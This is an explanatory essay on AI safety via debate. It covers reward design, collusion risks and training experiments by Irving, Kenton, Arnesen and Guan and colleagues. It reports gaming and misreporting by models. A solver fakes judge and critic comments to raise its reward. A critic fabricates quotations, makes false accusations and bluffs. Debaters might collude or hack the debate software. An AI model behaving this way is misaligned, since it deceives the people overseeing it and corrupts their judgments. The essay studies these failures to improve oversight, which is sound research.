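Irving and colleagues argue that rewarding both agents when both are honest would make things worse. We have no independent test of honesty, and if we had one we could use it directly. Suppose Alice lies and Bob notices. In a zero-sum game, he gains by exposing her. If both earn a point for appearing honest, he may lose his own point by exposing her, and he does better to back her up with a lie that fits hers.

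Gentler changes can have the same effect. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a post on an AI safety forum, considers a rule that both debaters lose if the judge ends up confused. That might improve a discussion between people. Now suppose that Bob has an even chance of winning and spots a fatal flaw in Alice's proposal that is hard to explain. If he mentions it, there is a 10% chance that he confuses the judge. Otherwise his chance of winning rises to 55%. With a confused judge counting as a draw, worth half a win, he can expect

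0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545,

which is better than the 0.5 he gets by keeping quiet. If confusion means that both lose, he can expect only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, so he says nothing about the flaw.

Zero-sum rewards also remove the incentive to trade favours across debates, because Bob loses whatever he gives Alice. But some bad incentives remain. A Go player who is behind will often start a risky fight, since a narrow defeat is no better than a heavy one, and Irving and colleagues expect losing debaters to gamble in the same way. They expect some to look for a subtle argument that might work, which is welcome, and others to bluff.

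To remedy this, they suggest that the judge give a score between −1 and 1 instead of only a verdict. Suppose honest play would give Alice a 20% chance of winning and an average score of −0.2. A bluff would put her ahead by 0.1 in 30% of cases, and in the rest Bob would expose it and she would score −1. If only the verdict counts, she should bluff. With scores, the bluff earns her −0.67 on average, so she should play honestly. The drawback is that the judge has to say how much better one side was, which is harder than picking a winner.

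Opposite rewards don't guarantee opposite aims, either. Irving and colleagues mention a debater that breaks into the software running the debate and arranges for both sides to win forever. A reader of the forum post raised a subtler possibility, that every win during training might involve both a finger near a button and a current in a wire. One system could come to pursue the finger and the other the current, and they could then work together to get both. The post's author added that opponents who disagree about facts can also want the same outcome. If you hate me and think a piece of chocolate is poison, and I think it is just chocolate, we will both be happy for me to eat it. The author expected that using two copies of one system would prevent most such cases.

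In a blog post about their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues also say that debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win. Systems that were already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They plan to begin debate training with systems that don't yet collude, and to train them in a way that discourages collusion. That seems sensible, but it means debate is better suited to keeping systems honest than to checking systems that nobody trusts.

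### The first trained debaters

Most experiments on debate have instructed existing models to argue, without training them further. Researchers have to train models on the reward to find out what effect it has.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did this with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small model even then. Two copies debated a question about a short story, one assigned the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the parts of the story that they quoted. At each turn, the researchers generated two speeches, continued the debate from each, and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side.

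This training raised the model's win rate in debates against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, although the training did not reward the debaters for that. A consultant trained to persuade the judge without an opponent also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at first. The consultant quoted about 70% fewer, though that figure varied a lot, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested a judge that had played no part in the training. Its ratings of the debaters' persuasiveness closely matched the original judge's (a correlation of 0.98), but its ratings of the consultants matched much less (0.51), so the consultants seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge.

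The debaters' replies to each other contributed surprisingly little:

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| one consultant | 68% |
| a consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| both consultants' speeches together, neither having seen the other's | 75% |
| a debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first row and the last come from hearing both sides. Single-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, were as accurate as two-turn debates. This fits poorly with the 2018 proposal, which relies on refutation, but it may only mean that small models were poor at refuting each other. The experiment also can't show whether rewarding a model for winning makes it honest, because the debaters did not choose what to defend.

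*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) compared models that defended what they believed with models that argued against it. The models were more persuasive when they defended their beliefs, which supports the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But arguing against their beliefs could lead them to produce more elaborate, higher-quality arguments. A model defending a false belief would presumably have the same advantage in persuasiveness as one defending a true belief.

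### An honest solver and a bluffing critic

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver, Alice, could give any answer to a mathematics problem. Without an opponent, she learned to manipulate the judge by writing comments that seemed to come from the judge itself or from a nonexistent critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell.

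When a critic, Bob, read her solutions, Alice dropped these tricks, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With Bob, her accuracy also stayed near its peak. That stability matters more than the two-point gain, because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training to avoid a collapse.

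Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and occasionally revealed this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". She then learned during training to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, as the researchers say, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to unlearn than a dishonest habit from earlier training.

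Bob, by contrast, learned to argue against Alice whichever instructions he had. If six of the judge's eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25, so he lost whenever he convinced the judge that a correct solution was correct. In some runs his instructions called him an "Honest Broker", whose first duty was to the truth and who should confirm correct solutions. In others they told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did under either prompt, and instead objected to skipped steps and ambiguous wording.

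Bob behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. He made up quotations from Alice's solution, falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and put his claims in capitals. When Alice was allowed a rebuttal, she also used capitals and attacked Bob. The extra round still kept the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable and Alice's answers more accurate.

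Unlike in the 2018 game, nobody assigns Alice a lie, but when she is right, Bob in effect has to lie to earn his reward. Kenton and colleagues accept this because users will receive only Alice's first answer, so they don't mind if Bob lies as long as he makes her answers better. They compare him to a defence lawyer who does everything possible for a client, guilty or not, and admit that Bob's shouting fell short of that ideal. It is also worrying that a single network played both parts, because the training that made it a more accurate solver also taught it to bluff as a critic. The researchers leave for later work whether debate training makes a model more or less deceptive elsewhere.

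In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward Bob for the truth in two ways. He learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from or too hard to change. Ignorance therefore doesn't fully explain Bob's bad arguments, since he could learn which solutions were wrong but had trouble using that knowledge to persuade this judge.

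In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies, which would let one of them go back to lying and win for a while. Kenton and colleagues later matched earlier versions of each player against later versions of the other. They found that both players improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of such cycles. They also describe a less reassuring experiment by another team, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with baseless objections.

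In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the protocol in which a prover breaks up a claim and an estimator gives probabilities for the parts. Both players began as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and they debated questions about long texts. Larger models made the final decision on what was true. The prover's rewards encouraged it to find claims that the estimator had misjudged. The estimator's penalty was the square of its error, so giving a true claim a probability of 0.7 led to a penalty of 0.09.

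The players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or into uninformative exchanges, although in theory honest play should have earned the highest reward. Guan and Hou conclude that training may not reach the honest equilibrium even with the right rewards, and they deny that the small size of their models fully explains the result. Their denial is hard to judge from models this small, some of which could not reliably follow the rules. Before any training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, and the scoring program recorded zero error.
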